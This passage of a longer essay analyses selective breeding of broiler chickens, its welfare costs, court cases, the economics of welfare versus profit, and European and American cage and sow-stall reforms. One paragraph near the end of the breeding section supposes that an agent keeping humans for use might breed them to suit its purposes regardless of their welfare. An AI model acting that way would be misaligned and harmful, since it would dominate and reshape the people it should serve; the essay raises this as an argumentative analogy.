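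The Chicken of Tomorrow contests began in the United States in 1945, sponsored by the supermarket chain A&P. Breeders sent in eggs, and the organisers hatched them, raised the chicks under the same conditions and judged the carcasses. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial broiler hybrids. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six.

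### How breeders choose birds

A breeding company keeps a few pedigree flocks, in which it measures every bird and records its parents. The offspring of the best birds then multiply over several generations before any of them produce broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Suppose each hen leaves 50 breeding daughters at each of three steps, and each hen in the last generation has 130 chicks. One pedigree hen would then have about 16 million broiler descendants (50 × 50 × 50 × 130). Choosing which few pedigree birds to breed can therefore change the bodies of a large part of the world's chickens within a few years.

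To compare birds that are good at different things, breeders give each one a single score, the selection index:

index = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is a measurement, such as weight at five weeks, and each b is the coefficient the breeder multiplies it by. The coefficients depend on how much money an improvement in each trait is worth, how strongly chicks inherit it, and how the traits vary together. *Identification of selection signatures involved in performance traits* describes a Brazilian line that researchers have selected since 1992 for body weight, feed conversion (the feed a bird needs per unit of weight gained), yield of cuts, breast weight, abdominal fat and other traits.

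Leaving a trait out of the index doesn't keep it constant, since the same genes often affect several traits. Geneticists call the resulting change a correlated response. When breeders select on one trait, X, the expected change in another trait, Y, in each generation is:

change in Y = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y)

Here i measures how strictly the breeder selects, the two h terms are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y. If X is growth and Y is leg weakness, then with the invented values i = 2, h(X) = 0.6, h(Y) = 0.4 and r = 0.2, leg weakness increases by about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Hardly anyone would notice that from one year to the next, but after 20 generations it would come to about two standard deviations. This is an example of a more general worry that pursuing an objective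 can harm whatever the objective leaves out.

### Old and new strains side by side

Modern chickens also get better feed and medicine than chickens did in the 1950s, so their size alone doesn't show what breeding has done. Some universities have kept flocks from that time going without selecting them for growth. Raising these birds beside modern ones on the same feed isolates the effect of genes.

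Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003) did this with a 1957 strain and a commercial strain from 2001. They gave some birds of each strain a diet typical of 1957 and others a diet typical of 2001. The average weights at 42 days were:

| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

On the modern diet, the modern birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the old ones. Modern feed made the old birds only 7% heavier but the modern birds 26% heavier, so breeding's share of the total gain depends on the diet used to compare the strains. It is 74% on the old diet and 98% on the modern one. Havenstein and colleagues estimated breeding's share at 85 to 90% overall.

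*The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* uses the same experiment to illustrate the effect of selection, but compares the 539-gram birds with the 2,672-gram birds, two groups that differed in diet as well as genes. It also reports that the modern birds reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while the old strain took more than 100 days.

Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of chicken on the same diet. The first had not been selectively bred since 1957, nor the second since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* calls the difference between the first and last a 460% improvement, but 4.2 kg is about 4.7 times 0.9 kg, an increase of about 370%. The 2005 strain also needed only 1.92 grams of feed for each gram gained, a third less than the 2.85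 grams the 1957 strain needed, which is a strong incentive for farmers. Part of the saving comes from the fact that a bird that reaches slaughter weight sooner uses less feed just to stay alive.

The birds have changed shape too. At five weeks, breast muscle makes up about 9% of body weight in a strain that has not been selectively bred since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern one.

These experiments leave little doubt that breeding caused most of the growth, but they don't show that the growth harms the birds, since a large animal can be healthy.

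### Lameness and heart failure

Researchers measure lameness by watching a chicken walk a few metres and giving it a gait score from 0 to 5. According to *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers*, a score of 1 means the bird has a slight defect that is hard to define, and 2 means it has a definite defect that doesn't hinder it. From 3 upwards, the defect affects how well the bird can move around.

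Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, scored 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks at an average age of 40 days. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* gives the breakdown for the higher scores:

| Gait score | How the bird walks | Share of birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Normally, or with a defect that doesn't hinder it | 72.4% |
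| 3 | With an obvious defect that makes it slower and less mobile | 24.3% |
| 4 | Only a couple of steps when driven, and then it sits | 3.1% |
| 5 | Not at all, or not for any distance | 0.2% |

More than a quarter of the birds walked badly, and about one in thirty could barely walk. Farmers had been culling the lamest birds, so the share that went lame at some point must have been higher.

Knowles and colleagues linked lameness to breed, but also to crowding, short nights and feed without whole wheat. Farmers can change the last three, and *The relationship between gait and automated recordings of individual broiler activity levels* notes that the flocks varied considerably. However, Knowles and colleagues thought that changing these conditions would probably also slow the birds' growth. If so, some of the better husbandry may work by keeping the birds from growing as fast as their genes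 allow.

The survey is also old. Fast-growing broilers now reach 2.2 kg at 34 or 35 days, so farmers can slaughter them younger than the birds Knowles and colleagues surveyed. Earlier slaughter would reduce lameness if it depended mainly on age, but not if it depended on weight.

The experiments with painkillers suggest that lameness hurts, though less conclusively than people often claim. *In pursuit of a better broiler* also describes lame birds as having trouble standing and doing less of what they may be motivated to do, which can frustrate them.

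Fast growth also strains the heart. A bird with more muscle needs more oxygen, so its heart must pump more blood through its lungs. In some birds the vessels of the lungs can't take the extra flow. Pressure builds up, the right side of the heart works harder, and the heart may fail. Fluid then collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. It is a particular problem at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* cites a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably damages the heart, and most broilers reach slaughter without dying of heart failure.

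### The hunger of parent birds

A broiler has to survive for only about six weeks, but its parents have to live for over a year and breed. The parents carry the same genes for appetite and growth. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become obese and lame or die of heart failure, and the hens would lay fewer good eggs, so farmers restrict their feed.

Savory, Maros and Rutter (1993) tested how hungry commercial rationing makes young parent birds. The rationed birds ate only a quarter to a half as much as birds that could eat freely, and they were highly motivated to eat at all times, even after a meal. Rationed birds also peck repeatedly at things that aren't food, much as hungry sows bite the bars of their crates.

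The problem seems to have got worse. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that breeders select male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for both reproduction and growth, although these two traits conflict. As the birds' capacity for growth increased, farmers restricted their feed more tightly, and the birds' body fat fell by about half in 30 years.

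Parent birds are a small minority. If each hen produces about 140 chicks, farmers worldwide need roughly half a billion hens to supply one year's broilers. But the parent birds' hunger is the clearest harm from selective breeding, because changing the shed doesn't remove it. Farmers with modern parent birds can either keep them hungry or let them eat until they become ill. Diluting the feed with fibre can fill the birds' stomachs, but it is not clear how much less hungry they feel.

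### Slower-growing strains

If genes cause much of the harm, slower-growing birds should be better off. *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*, the 2020 farm trial, compared a fast-growing breed kept at two densities with two breeds that gained less than 50 grams a day and were kept only at the lower density. It found few differences between the two densities within the fast-growing breed. The fast-growing birds at the higher density walked worst, had the most skin burns and the highest death rate, and scratched at the ground less than the slower-growing birds. The fairest comparison is between breeds at the lower density, where the differences were smaller.

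*Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* reports a trial in which a fast-growing strain weighed about 2.2 kg at 36 days and a slower-growing strain reached that weight at 49 days. If a farmer needs a week to clean the shed between flocks, switching to the slower strain means raising about 23% fewer birds a year in the same building.

Slower-growing birds also eat more in total. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* reports a model in which a bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27% more feed energy than a fast-growing bird. FarmingUK's *Fast-growing breed row erupts after firms quit Better Chicken Commitment* gives an industry estimate of only about 10%. The two figures needn't conflict, because "slower-growing" covers everything from birds that take one extra week to birds that take three. Welfare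 and cost figures should therefore be compared for birds that grow at the same rate.

The same model suggests that broilers are close to their biological limit for growth rate. Even at the fastest rate that seems possible, a bird would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and need 8% less feed energy. Breeders may therefore have less to gain from faster growth in future than they had in 1957.

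Not all the evidence favours slow growth. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* examined Danish broilers that had died or that farmers had culled. Over 10% had leg disorders, and the share did not differ significantly between types of production. This conflicts with earlier work, but the study is a weak test of how common lameness is because it excluded lame birds that survived to slaughter at 35 days. Also, an equal share of leg disorders among dead birds indicates equal risk only if the types of production have equal total death rates.

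The poultry vet Adrian Knoetze raises a different objection, that a focus on breed could distract people from management, shed conditions and training (Webb 2026, *Row breaks out over 'disastrous' chicken welfare plan*). The differences between companies in Dawkins's experiment on stocking density support him up to a point. However, those companies presumably all raised fast-growing birds, so their results can't show how much a slower breed would have helped. In Webb's article, Marc Cooper of the animal charity RSPCA calls fast growth the biggest single welfare issue in the UK because it affects so many animals.

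Slower-growing chickens also spend longer on the farm. The 13 extra days are an improvement only if they are good enough, which depends partly on how many hours of pain each kind of bird endures.

### Fast growth in court

English regulations allow an animal to be farmed only if its genes or physical characteristics make it reasonable to expect that farming won't harm its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, a charity, argued that the government had misread this rule when it allowed farmers to keep fast-growing chickens. The charity lost in the High Court in 2023 and appealed.

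In *Humane League UK v Secretary of State for Environment* (2024), the Court of Appeal ruled against the charity but accepted much of its interpretation of the rule. The court held that the rule requires a comparison with animals of the same species not bred in the same way. The harm doesn't need to be obvious, though minor or short-lived effects don't count. If a breed's genes cause such harm, its productivity is not a defence.

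The judges dismissed the appeal because the evidence about the birds was controversial and they could not resolve it. The government had challenged the validity of the trials, and by the end of the hearing the charity had stopped asking the court to declare the government's policy unlawful. The Independent's *Farming rules prioritise animal welfare over profit, Court of Appeal judge says* is right about the rule, but the judgment did not make any farmer change breed. The BBC's *Frankenchickens* reported that the charity was considering legal action against large producers.

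Such a case would depend on the kind of evidence described above, because side-by-side trials make the comparison that the court called for. But the court limited the rule to harm that a farmer can't prevent by improving the animal's surroundings. A producer could therefore cite the lower rates of lameness in flocks given longer nights, and the charity would have to show that harm remains even in the best conditions.

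An American case got less far. In *Legal Impact for Chickens files its first lawsuit*, Alene announced that her organisation was representing two Costco shareholders. They accused the retailer's executives of causing it to break state laws against neglecting livestock, because many of its chickens allegedly grew so fast that they couldn't stand under their own weight. Alene later wrote in *KFC supplier sued for cruelty* that the judge dismissed the case without a written opinion, so we can learn little from it about whether such breeding is legal.

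Governments and companies may act before the courts do. Norway's meat industry has promised to stop using the fastest-growing breeds by the end of 2027. The Journal's *Fast-growing chickens are widely farmed in Ireland* reports that in October 2026 Denmark's animal welfare minister called for a ban in Denmark and across the EU. Journalists had filmed birds struggling to stand at a large Danish producer, which gave them fewer hours of darkness than the law requires so that they would eat more. In September the Dutch cabinet sent parliament rules that would end the use of fast-growing broilers, among other reforms. Blik op Nieuws' *Dierenwelzijn in de veehouderij naar een hoger niveau* reports that the measures will be phased in towards 2040.

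### When breeding for output helps the animals

Breeding companies eventually put leg and heart health into the index. Since the early 1990s, Aviagen has measured the oxygen in its pedigree birds' blood to identify those at risk of ascites. Kapell and colleagues (2012) studied 25 years of records from three of its lines and found that leg disorders had become less common. Genes for higher weight tended to go with worse legs, but the correlation was weak enough for breeders to improve both at once. The records cover only the company's own pedigree birds, so they don't show how well the birds' descendants walk on ordinary farms.

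The geneticist William Muir reported a more dramatic success in 1996 with laying hens that had intact beaks and lived in group cages, where many pecked each other to death. Breeders normally choose the individual hens that lay best, but in a crowded cage a hen may lay well partly because she bullies the others, so choosing her can make the next generation more aggressive. Muir instead housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family based on its performance.

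Within a few generations, annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because hens lived longer, but the surviving hens also laid more often. Conditions can vary from year to year, so the fall in deaths might not have been entirely genetic. In a follow-up experiment, Craig and Muir kept the selected hens alongside unselected hens and a commercial strain, and far fewer of the selected hens died.

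Muir's hens and the broilers fared differently because the harms they suffered affected output differently. Dead hens lay no eggs, so a family that pecked each other to death scored badly once Muir measured the whole cage. But a lame broiler can still gain plenty of weight before slaughter, and a hungry parent hen produces more chicks than an obese one. Selection for output therefore works against fatal pecking, does little to prevent lameness and can favour hunger, so broiler breeders could get a worse result than Muir without being any less kind.

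This also helps explain the later improvements in broilers. Deaths from heart failure and carcasses unfit for sale cost money, so breeders had a commercial reason to reduce them. They had less reason to address mild limps or pain that didn't slow growth. Even Muir's success was partial in this way. His hens stopped killing each other, but they still had no nest, and the egg count couldn't show whether they missed one.

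Breeding therefore extends premise 2, that cost mainly sets the conditions in which animals live. Cost has also shaped the animals' bodies, which are harder to change back than their housing. A modern parent hen released into a meadow still has an appetite that can kill her. An agent that kept humans for use might likewise alter them to suit its purpose, although selective breeding would be slow, because a human generation takes decades and a chicken generation less than a year. Muir's experiment shows that such changes need not be for the worse. If aggression or distress made humans less useful, the agent would have a reason to breed it out of them, even if it cared nothing for their welfare.

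## Welfare and profit: economic models and farm accounts

Breeding for output helped Muir's hens but harmed broilers, and changes in housing can also help or harm the animals. McInerney (2002), an agricultural economist at the University of Exeter, plotted an animal's welfare against its productivity as a curve to show when the two rise together and when raising one lowers the other.

The curve starts at point A with an animal in the wild, which produces little for people. When people feed and shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away, it produces more and is also better off, so the curve rises to a peak at B. Beyond B, people can get more out of the animal only by making its life worse, for instance by breeding it to grow faster than its legs can bear. At C the animal can't survive the strain, and output collapses too.

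A farmer who cares only about profit won't stop at B, because customers pay for the eggs and not for the hen's comfort. But the farmer also has to keep some distance from C, because an infection or a hot week can kill a flock that is already near its limit. McInerney concludes that if nobody values welfare, it is rational to operate "as close to point C as is prudent". Some people think heart failure in broilers and lameness in dairy cows are signs that farmers have already come very close to C.

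The law sets a minimum, D, somewhere above C, and forbids anything worse as cruelty. McInerney thinks most farmers and shoppers would choose a point between B and D, because eventually saving a little more on food no longer makes up for their discomfort about the animals.

McInerney's curve is conceptual, and nobody has measured it. Its vertical axis is welfare as people perceive it, which may differ from how the animal feels. He guesses that most people would put housed broilers near the bottom and free-range poultry much higher. In the Danish survey, however, nearly nine in ten free-range and organic hens had broken keels.

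He also argues that the curve is steep near the bottom, where giving up a little output would improve welfare a lot. Stocking density doesn't fit this well. In the British experiment with 2.7 million broilers, sheds at 34 kilograms per square metre produced 19% less chicken per flock than sheds at 42, but the share of birds with the best gait was only six percentage points higher. Drier litter or longer nights might improve welfare more for the same loss of output.

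### Why farmers count profit per building

McInerney's horizontal axis shows output per animal, but a farmer who owns a building wants the most profit from the whole building, because it costs the same to put up and insure whether it is full or half full. In the British broiler sheds, birds at the highest density grew about 5% more slowly than birds at the lowest, but each flock produced about 50% more meat from the same floor area.

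Here is an invented example with hens. Eggs sell at $0.08 each, a hen costs $15 a year to keep, and a cage costs $20 a year. The more hens share a cage, the fewer eggs each one lays. Then:

profit per cage = hens × (eggs per hen × $0.08 − $15) − $20

| Hens per cage | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Profit per cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 290 | 1,160 | $12.80 |
| 5 | 280 | 1,400 | $17.00 |
| 6 | 265 | 1,590 | $17.20 |
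| 7 | 240 | 1,680 | $9.40 |

If egg-laying is a guide to welfare, each hen does best at four to a cage, but profit peaks at six. Adding the sixth hen lowers output per hen by 15 eggs but raises the cage's total by 190. Those extra eggs sell for $15.20, slightly more than the hen costs. A seventh hen would add only 90 eggs, worth $7.20, so the farmer stops at six even though the cage's total output is still rising.

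The sixth hen earns the farmer only 20 cents, so a small fall in the price of eggs would make five the best number. Five hens also give the lowest cost per egg, 6.8 cents, so if competition drove the price down to that level, farmers would settle on five, which is still more than four. If the cage cost only $5 a year, four hens would give the lowest cost per egg. Farmers therefore have the strongest incentive to crowd hens when housing is expensive compared with the hens.

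Egg farms have thin margins. Rutgers' *Costs and Returns for Independent Table Egg Layers*, a sample budget, lists total costs of $991,764 and a net return of $59,672, about 6% of sales. Fixed costs, mostly buildings and equipment, are $113,768. If the farmer kept 10% fewer hens in the same buildings and each hen laid as well as before, fixed costs would stay the same, but sales would fall by about $24,000 more than feed and other variable costs. This would cut the net return by 40%.

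However, the budget shows how extra space could pay. Most of the farm's costs rise and fall with the number of hens, so the farmer would break even if each remaining hen laid about 2.5% more eggs. Trials can measure whether hens respond that strongly.

### Trials of cage space

American cages usually hold five to ten hens, according to Purdue Extension's *Cage-free Egg Production*, and the industry's guidelines recommend 67 to 86 square inches for each, or about 430 to 555 square centimetres. Farmers have experimented with smaller allowances for decades. Carlson, Holmquist and Plumart (1971), in *Cage Density and Hen Laying Performance*, put three to six hens in cages 16 inches wide, after some American farmers had cut the usual 4 inches of cage width per hen to 3. The last column of this table multiplies their laying rates by the number of hens:

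| Hens per cage | Eggs per 100 living hens per day | Deaths in 16 weeks | Eggs per cage per day, before deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.3 | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 6.6% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 6.0% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 9.4% | 4.2 |

The hens kept three to a cage laid best and were least likely to die, but Carlson and his colleagues recommended five because of the costs of feed and investment. This resembles the invented example, except that laying did not decline between four hens and six. The main drawback of crowding was more deaths. The trial didn't test space alone, since only the cages with five or six hens had perches. It also lasted only 16 weeks, a small part of a hen's laying life.

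Rios, Bertechini and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Cage Density on the Performance*, studied hens in Brazil from 25 to 84 weeks of age, with 10, 12 or 14 to a cage. The most crowded hens had 321 square centimetres each, about half a sheet of A4 paper. Up to 44 weeks, density made no significant difference to laying. After that, the most crowded hens laid about 3% fewer eggs than the least crowded. They also ate less, so the saving on feed made up for some of the lost eggs.

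In the first phase, 6% of the most crowded hens died, compared with about 1% of the others. That was roughly seven hens in the crowded cages and one in each of the other groups, which is weak evidence on its own. The researchers also replaced the dead hens with spares, so the laying figures don't reflect the eggs a real farm would have lost when hens died. They recommended 12 hens to a cage up to 45 weeks and 10 after that, though even 10 gave each hen less space than the old European minimum.

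Other trials disagree about how much crowding reduces laying. Malheiros, in *Influence of Laying Hen Stress Due to Differing Cage Densities*, reports that most studies find fewer eggs and more deaths at higher densities, but some contradict this. Ramos, Anderson and Adams (1986), in *Effects of type of cage partition, cage shape, and bird density*, found that hens with 464 square centimetres each produced 4.9% more eggs than more crowded hens. This figure counts every hen put in the cages, including those that later died. Rios and colleagues cite an American experiment in which hens laid 2.1% fewer eggs when the space for each hen fell from 406 to 316 square centimetres.

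Returning to 406 would mean keeping 22% fewer hens in the building. On the Rutgers figures, each remaining hen would have to lay about 6.5% more eggs to make up for the missing hens, so a gain of about 2% would be far too small. This is a rough check, because it combines a budget and an experiment from different farms and leaves out deaths.

Group size can affect both hen welfare and profit, even when each hen has the same amount of space. WATTAgNet's *2004 new layer feed conversion report available* describes a North Carolina State University test that compared cages of six and eight hens, with 64 square inches per hen in both. More hens died in the larger groups, which left less egg income after feed costs.

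In cages that are already fairly roomy, extra space seems to benefit the hens without giving the farmer a reason to add it. In a trial reported by Canadian Poultry Magazine, hens in the more crowded furnished cages had worse feathers but laid just as many eggs.

Cages took time to become the profitable choice. Richardson (1954), in *Economic Studies of Egg & Poultry Production*, examined the accounts of 51 flocks in north-west England and found the lowest profit per bird in the battery group, partly because those hens laid poorly. But profit per bird is the wrong measure for a system whose advantage is fitting more birds into a building. Auburn University's *Poultry Housing Information Series* advises that high density maximises production per house but may pay only if the farmer can meet stricter management demands. Ventilation mistakes do less damage in a house with fewer birds.

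### What better conditions cost

Keeping pregnant sows in group pens instead of gestation crates adds about 6 cents to the cost of a retail pound of pork, or 2% of a $2.80 price. The estimate is by a graduate student of the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, who cites it in *Alternative swine production systems and the hog welfare controversy*. Pork from pigs with both shelter and pasture costs about 14 cents a pound more than pork from the crate system. Norwood thinks a general switch would probably add more than that, since the 14-cent figure comes from farmers who already know how to keep pigs outdoors.

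Group pens can be cheaper to build than crates, which take a lot of steel. The Humane Society of the United States, which campaigns against crates, cites a Canadian comparison in which a group house with 1.7 square metres per sow cost 30% less per sow to build than crates. But the difference depends on space and design, and the larger pens that keep groups peaceful would reduce the saving.

Keeping hens in barns costs more than keeping them in cages. Don Bell, a poultry specialist at the University of California, put the cost of housing a hen in a barn at $19, about twice the cost in a cage house. Depreciation and interest on the difference come to 5.2 cents per dozen eggs. Litter adds 0.4 cents and extra labour 1.75 cents, for a total of about 7 cents a dozen before any difference in feed costs. These figures are old, and the labour estimate assumes that barns need 50% more daily work. Estimates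 of the rise in egg prices if the whole United States went cage-free include 21% and 25% or more. Under the lower estimate, consumption would fall by only about 4%, so most people would pay the higher price rather than give up eggs.

Slower-growing chickens cost more to raise because they eat more and spend longer in the shed. Suppose, for illustration, that feed makes up 65% of the cost of raising a broiler and housing 15%. If a bird takes 49 days to reach slaughter weight instead of 36, and cleaning the shed between flocks takes a week, its share of the housing costs rises by 30%. If it also eats 10% more feed, as the industry estimates, the total cost rises by about 11%. A bird that takes 56 days and needs 27% more feed would cost about 25% more. Giving the birds more space would increase both figures.

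McInerney points out that such increases raise shop prices by a smaller percentage, because the price of food also covers processing, transport and retailing. Even for eggs, the farm's costs are no more than half of the final price. If those costs rose by 20% and nothing else changed, a box of eggs would cost at most 10% more. Actual premiums can be far larger. In December 2013 Norwood paid $4.49 a pound at Whole Foods for ham from pigs kept in group pens with some bedding, while an ordinary supermarket was selling ham for $1.69. He would have expected a difference of 2 to 5% from farm costs alone. He suspects that small supply chains are inefficient and that Whole Foods could charge more because its customers were willing to pay.

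### Why cheap improvements don't happen by themselves

Farmers mostly gave up crates only when a law forced them to, which is puzzling if crate-free pork costs only 2% more. Norwood and his colleague Jayson Lusk told shoppers in three American cities about the two systems, then auctioned pork chops for real money. On average, people bid 45 cents a pound more for pork from group pens, over seven times the extra cost. Norwood doesn't think they would pay this in a supermarket. In the experiment, they had just learned about sows and knew that researchers were watching.

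Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare*, add a reason that would apply even to well-informed shoppers. One purchase helps very few animals, so someone who cares about sows in general may buy the cheap pork and hope others pay for the improvement. People who never eat pork may also care about sows, but they have no purchase to make. The market therefore provides less welfare than people would collectively pay for. Lusk and Norwood tried to measure this shared value in an experiment with real money. The average was large, but a small minority of participants accounted for it.

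The pig's own preferences count for even less. Lusk and Norwood imagine asking a pig how much corn it would give up for an extra square metre of pen. Multiplying that by the price of corn gives the pig's willingness to pay in dollars. If it would give up 20 kilograms and corn cost 20 cents a kilogram, the extra space would be worth $4 to the pig. But the producer decides how much food and space it gets, and the pig can't make the trade. In their model, people's willingness to pay for better conditions is:

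value to people = private benefit + λ × the animals' willingness to pay

The private benefit might be better-tasting meat. The factor λ (lambda) depends on how much people care about the animals and how many animals the change affects. For someone who doesn't care about the animals, λ is zero, and only the taste of the meat counts, however badly the pig wants more space.

This gives premise 2 some support, because even a tiny difference in cost can determine how an animal lives. If a farm with a 6% margin raised its costs by 2% and couldn't charge more, it would lose about a third of its net return. Most of its customers would hardly notice a 2% price increase, but the farmer can't count on getting the higher price while competitors sell for less.

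### When better welfare pays

McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, argues that improving welfare inevitably has a cost. On his own curve, that is true only of farms past point B. Marian Dawkins (2016), in *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, thinks that many farms could still improve both welfare and profit. Better welfare can reduce deaths and disease and improve the product. Birds with burnt hocks sell for less, and so do ulcerated feet in East Asia, where people eat birds' feet. Dawkins also cites evidence that straw bedding can pay for itself on dairy farms by preventing foot disorders. World Animal Protection's *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014) gives similar examples, such as gentle handling, which is associated with faster growth and prevents bruises that spoil the meat.

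Death rates give strong evidence that farmers can gain money from healthier birds. In Dawkins's own experiment with broilers, the worst shed lost about ten times as many birds as the best. According to Tilbrook (2015), feather pecking in hens can raise the cost of producing eggs by 7 to 12%, and cannibalism can kill 25 to 30% of a flock. But farmers can also reduce these losses by trimming beaks, which hurts the birds and may cost less than better housing.

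The other benefits Dawkins lists are less certain or don't go to the farmer. She calls it speculative that less stressed animals will need fewer antibiotics. If healthier chickens pass fewer infections to people, much of the gain goes to the public. She doesn't expect shoppers to solve the problem either, since many who say in surveys that they will pay more choose the cheapest product in the shop.

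Dawkins defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants. Most of the savings she lists come from health, so they give a farmer little reason to provide something a hen wants, such as a nest. Even for health, an animal's value limits what a farmer will spend, so it may pay to call a vet for a lame cow but hardly ever for a single lame chicken.

Dawkins agrees that extra space is one of the most expensive improvements, since financial returns rise with stocking density. In a more hopeful example from Tilbrook, increasing the floor space per sow from 1.4 to 3.0 square metres raised productivity from 60% to 75%. Each sow became 25% more productive, but productivity per square metre fell by 42%. The change could still pay if floor space is cheap compared with the sow's feed and care, but probably not for a farmer with one full building and no money to extend it.

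Her most hopeful argument is that the conflict depends on today's breeds and technology. Breeders could select for health as well as yield, and cameras that track how a flock moves can reveal lameness or infection early. McInerney also wants science to push the whole curve outwards, so that animals are better off at the same level of output. But a farmer can use such advances to raise output instead of welfare. Vitamin D and medicated feed made animals healthier in confinement, and farmers used them to confine more animals. Cameras that give early warning of disease could likewise make it prudent to work closer to point C.

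## What laws and buyers' pledges changed

About 48% of American laying hens lived outside cages in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. The share has grown almost five-fold since 2012, according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*. Farmers on thin margins rarely give hens extra space unless it pays for itself, and much of the growth is explained by laws and large egg buyers' pledges. These laws and pledges can therefore help test whether conditions improve without someone who both cares about the animals and has power over the producer.

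These reforms are imperfect natural experiments. The rules change for some farms and not for others, but places that pass such laws probably had more people who cared about animals to begin with. Still, most of the world's laying hens remain in bare cages, which suggests that farms don't give up cages without reforms.

### Europe's bans on bare cages and sow stalls

In 1999 the European Union decided to ban bare battery cages from January 2012. In 2001 it agreed a four-week limit on sow stalls, which applied from January 2013. The rules covered every laying hen and sow in the EU except those on the smallest farms. When the first deadline passed, tens of millions of hens were still in bare cages. The European Commission began legal proceedings against 13 of the 27 member countries over hens, and a year later against nine over sows. The farmers who missed the hen deadline had known about it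 for 12 years, so it is very unlikely that they would have given up cages without one.

Egg prices rose sharply in early 2012 as farmers emptied old cages, then fell back by 2013 once they had restocked. Little production seems to have left the EU, which remained a net exporter of eggs and pork.

Britain banned sow stalls on its own in 1999, and its breeding herd shrank by more than 40% over the next decade. Shops made up the difference with imports, many of them from farms that still used stalls. But a strong pound, swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 also hurt British pig farmers, so it is unclear how much of the decline the ban caused.

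The law still allowed furnished cages, and more than half of EU hens lived in them in the mid-2010s. By 2025 the share had fallen to 34.5%, or 135.2 million hens, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. No EU-wide law required this change, but some countries had passed stricter laws of their own, and many supermarkets had stopped selling eggs from caged hens.

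The Commission missed its 2023 deadline for a proposal on cages that 1.4 million people had petitioned for. It was still explaining the delay in July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*. The Commission now plans to publish proposals on hens and broilers by the end of 2026 and on pigs in 2027, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*.

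Harvey (2026), in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*, was the first to report on a draft of the hen proposal that leaked in November. Existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert, possibly until 2040, and hatcheries would have to stop routinely killing male chicks, of which they kill about 330 million a year. The Commission planned to present the proposal on 9 December, and the text could still change before then. Britain has proposed ending furnished cages by 2032 but had not made a final decision by late November.

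According to the draft, the extra cost would be about 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of it for sparing male chicks, and shop prices would rise by about 0.53%. If the other 0.2 cents is an average over all EU eggs, it comes to about 0.6 cents for each egg that now comes from a caged hen. A long transition saves shoppers a fraction of a cent per egg because farmers can wait until their cages wear out, but hens could spend another 12 years in cages.

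### Proposition 12 and other American state laws

California's voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* reports that 63% of voters, more than 7.5 million people, supported it. The law requires cage-free housing for hens and at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres) for each breeding sow. It applies to eggs and whole cuts of pork sold in California, wherever the animals lived. This is the main difference from Britain's stall ban, which did not bind farmers abroad.

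From 2015, an earlier California law required more space for hens. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that California had about 35% fewer hens by mid-2016 than it would have had without the rules. A good deal of production left the state, but farmers elsewhere had to give their hens the same space to sell eggs in California. Egg prices in the markets the economists studied were about 33% higher at first, but only 9% higher by the last six months of their data.

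The newer laws' effect on prices is harder to determine. CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* reports that the average price of a dozen eggs reached a record $6.22 in March 2025, two months after Michigan's cage-free law took effect. The federal government blamed such laws for high prices, but bird flu had also killed millions of hens. The Justice Department has also reached a proposed settlement with three large producers over claims that they coordinated to raise prices.

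Later prices suggest that the laws were not the main cause of the price spike. Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* reports that retail prices fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen over the year to early 2026, while the number of cage-free hens rose by 16%. If cage-free housing had caused most of the spike, prices should have stayed high. The laws may still raise prices by a smaller amount that can't be seen in a national average. Arizona's agriculture department estimated that its cage-free rule would raise wholesale prices by up to 39 cents a dozen, or less than $8.80 a year for the average person, according to KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026).

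Compliance has been good where states gave farmers time. Michigan passed its cage-free egg law in 2019 and began enforcing it at the end of 2024. Nancy Barr, who represents the state's poultry farmers, says in Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026) that the industry is now fully cage-free.

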